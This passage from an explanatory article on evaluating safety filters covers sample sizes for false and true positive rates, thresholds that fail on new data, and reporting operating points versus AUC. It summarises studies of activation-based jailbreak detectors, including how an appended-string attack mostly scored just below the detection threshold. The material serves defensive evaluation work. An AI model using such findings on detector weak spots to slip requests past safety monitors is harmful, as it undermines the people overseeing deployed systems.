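These minimums control the FPR but don't make the estimate of TPR precise. The ROC curve is steep at its left end, so a small error in FPR causes a large error in TPR. The next table gives approximate standard errors of the estimated TPR with 100 harmful items. It uses the smooth curve that fits filter A's labels under the equal-variance normal model, which has a TPR of 0.42 at 1% FPR and 0.17 at 0.1%.

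| Harmless items | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | Not measurable |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An evaluator needs at least 1,000 harmless items for a 1% false positive rate and around 10,000 for 0.1%. With more harmless items than that, the 100 harmful items are the main source of error. Harmless messages are usually easy to collect, although someone has to check that they are harmless.

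### Thresholds that fail on new data

The sample-size formulas also hold only if the test items come from the same source as the traffic. If they don't, a threshold can fail even though the AUC stays the same. Suppose filter A's log-odds are higher by 1 for every message on a new platform, perhaps because people there write more bluntly. The AUC is still 0.916, but items that used to score 0.4 now score above 0.5, and the FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

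Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured such failures in detectors that use a model's internal activity to spot jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the FPR of one detector, MTK, was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Calibrating on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower FPR, so the small size of the calibration set wasn't the main cause.

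Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%, but detection fell. For a linear probe on Llama 2, average detection across twelve types of attack dropped from 95% to 71%. At a target FPR of 1%, no detector based on internal activity averaged more than 42% detection, although average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

One type of attack, SAA, adds a specially constructed string to a harmful request. MTK on Llama 2 separated these attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.942, but it caught only 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. Most of the attacks scored just below the threshold that gives a 5.4% FPR, which neither the AUC nor a single operating point would show.

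Other recent tests found similar failures:

- In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold set for 5% false alarms on one set of harmless prompts gave 31% on XSTest's safe prompts.
- In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), thresholds with the same target gave FPRs as high as 79% on another dataset.
- In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies flagged 15 of 192 new ones from one model and 69 of 192 from another. The new replies came from different request templates and source formats.

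A small sample can't explain the last result. If a classifier flags none of 192 items, its true FPR on similar items is very unlikely to be above 1.6%, but the new rates were 7.8% and 35.9%.

The remedy is to set the threshold on harmless messages from the deployment itself. When *Train Once, Transfer Where?* did this for XSTest, false alarms returned to about 5%. If harm is rare, a deployer can set the threshold approximately without labels, because the share of all traffic flagged is close to the false positive rate (FPR). For example, when 1% of messages are harmful, Filter A's strict threshold flags 2.48% of traffic, not far above its true FPR of 2%.

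### The case for reporting only the operating point

All of these remedies require an adjustable threshold, but many filters ship with a fixed prompt and return one word. Their users get only one TPR and one FPR, so an evaluator could reasonably report those two numbers with confidence intervals and leave out AUC.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows that the right measure depends on how users will set the threshold. If the threshold is fixed, the right measure is accuracy, or balanced accuracy when the evaluator wants both classes to count equally. If users choose what share of items to flag, the right measure is AUC. In the paper's example, model A has an AUC of 0.79 and model B 0.67. With both thresholds fixed at 0.5, model A has the higher expected loss, 0.510 compared with 0.375. If users choose the share to flag according to how much each type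 of error matters to them, model A has the lower expected loss, 0.188 compared with 0.248.

For filter A, such a report would give a TPR of 0.80 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.87) and an FPR of 0.10 (0.06 to 0.17). A deployer can work out from these rates that, if 1% of messages are harmful, between 4% and 14% of flags will be correct. An AUC of 0.916 wouldn't help with that calculation, and users can't act on scores they can't see.

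This is a strong argument for anyone choosing between finished products. The two rates fully describe the filter on traffic like the test set, but a different mix of harms or of harmless messages would change them.

The argument is weaker for people who can still change the filter. MedGemma always answers "no" to the question about clear chest X-rays, which is useless to a hospital that receives only those answers. The high AUC of the token scores is more useful to the developer, because it shows that a different threshold would fix most of the problem without retraining.
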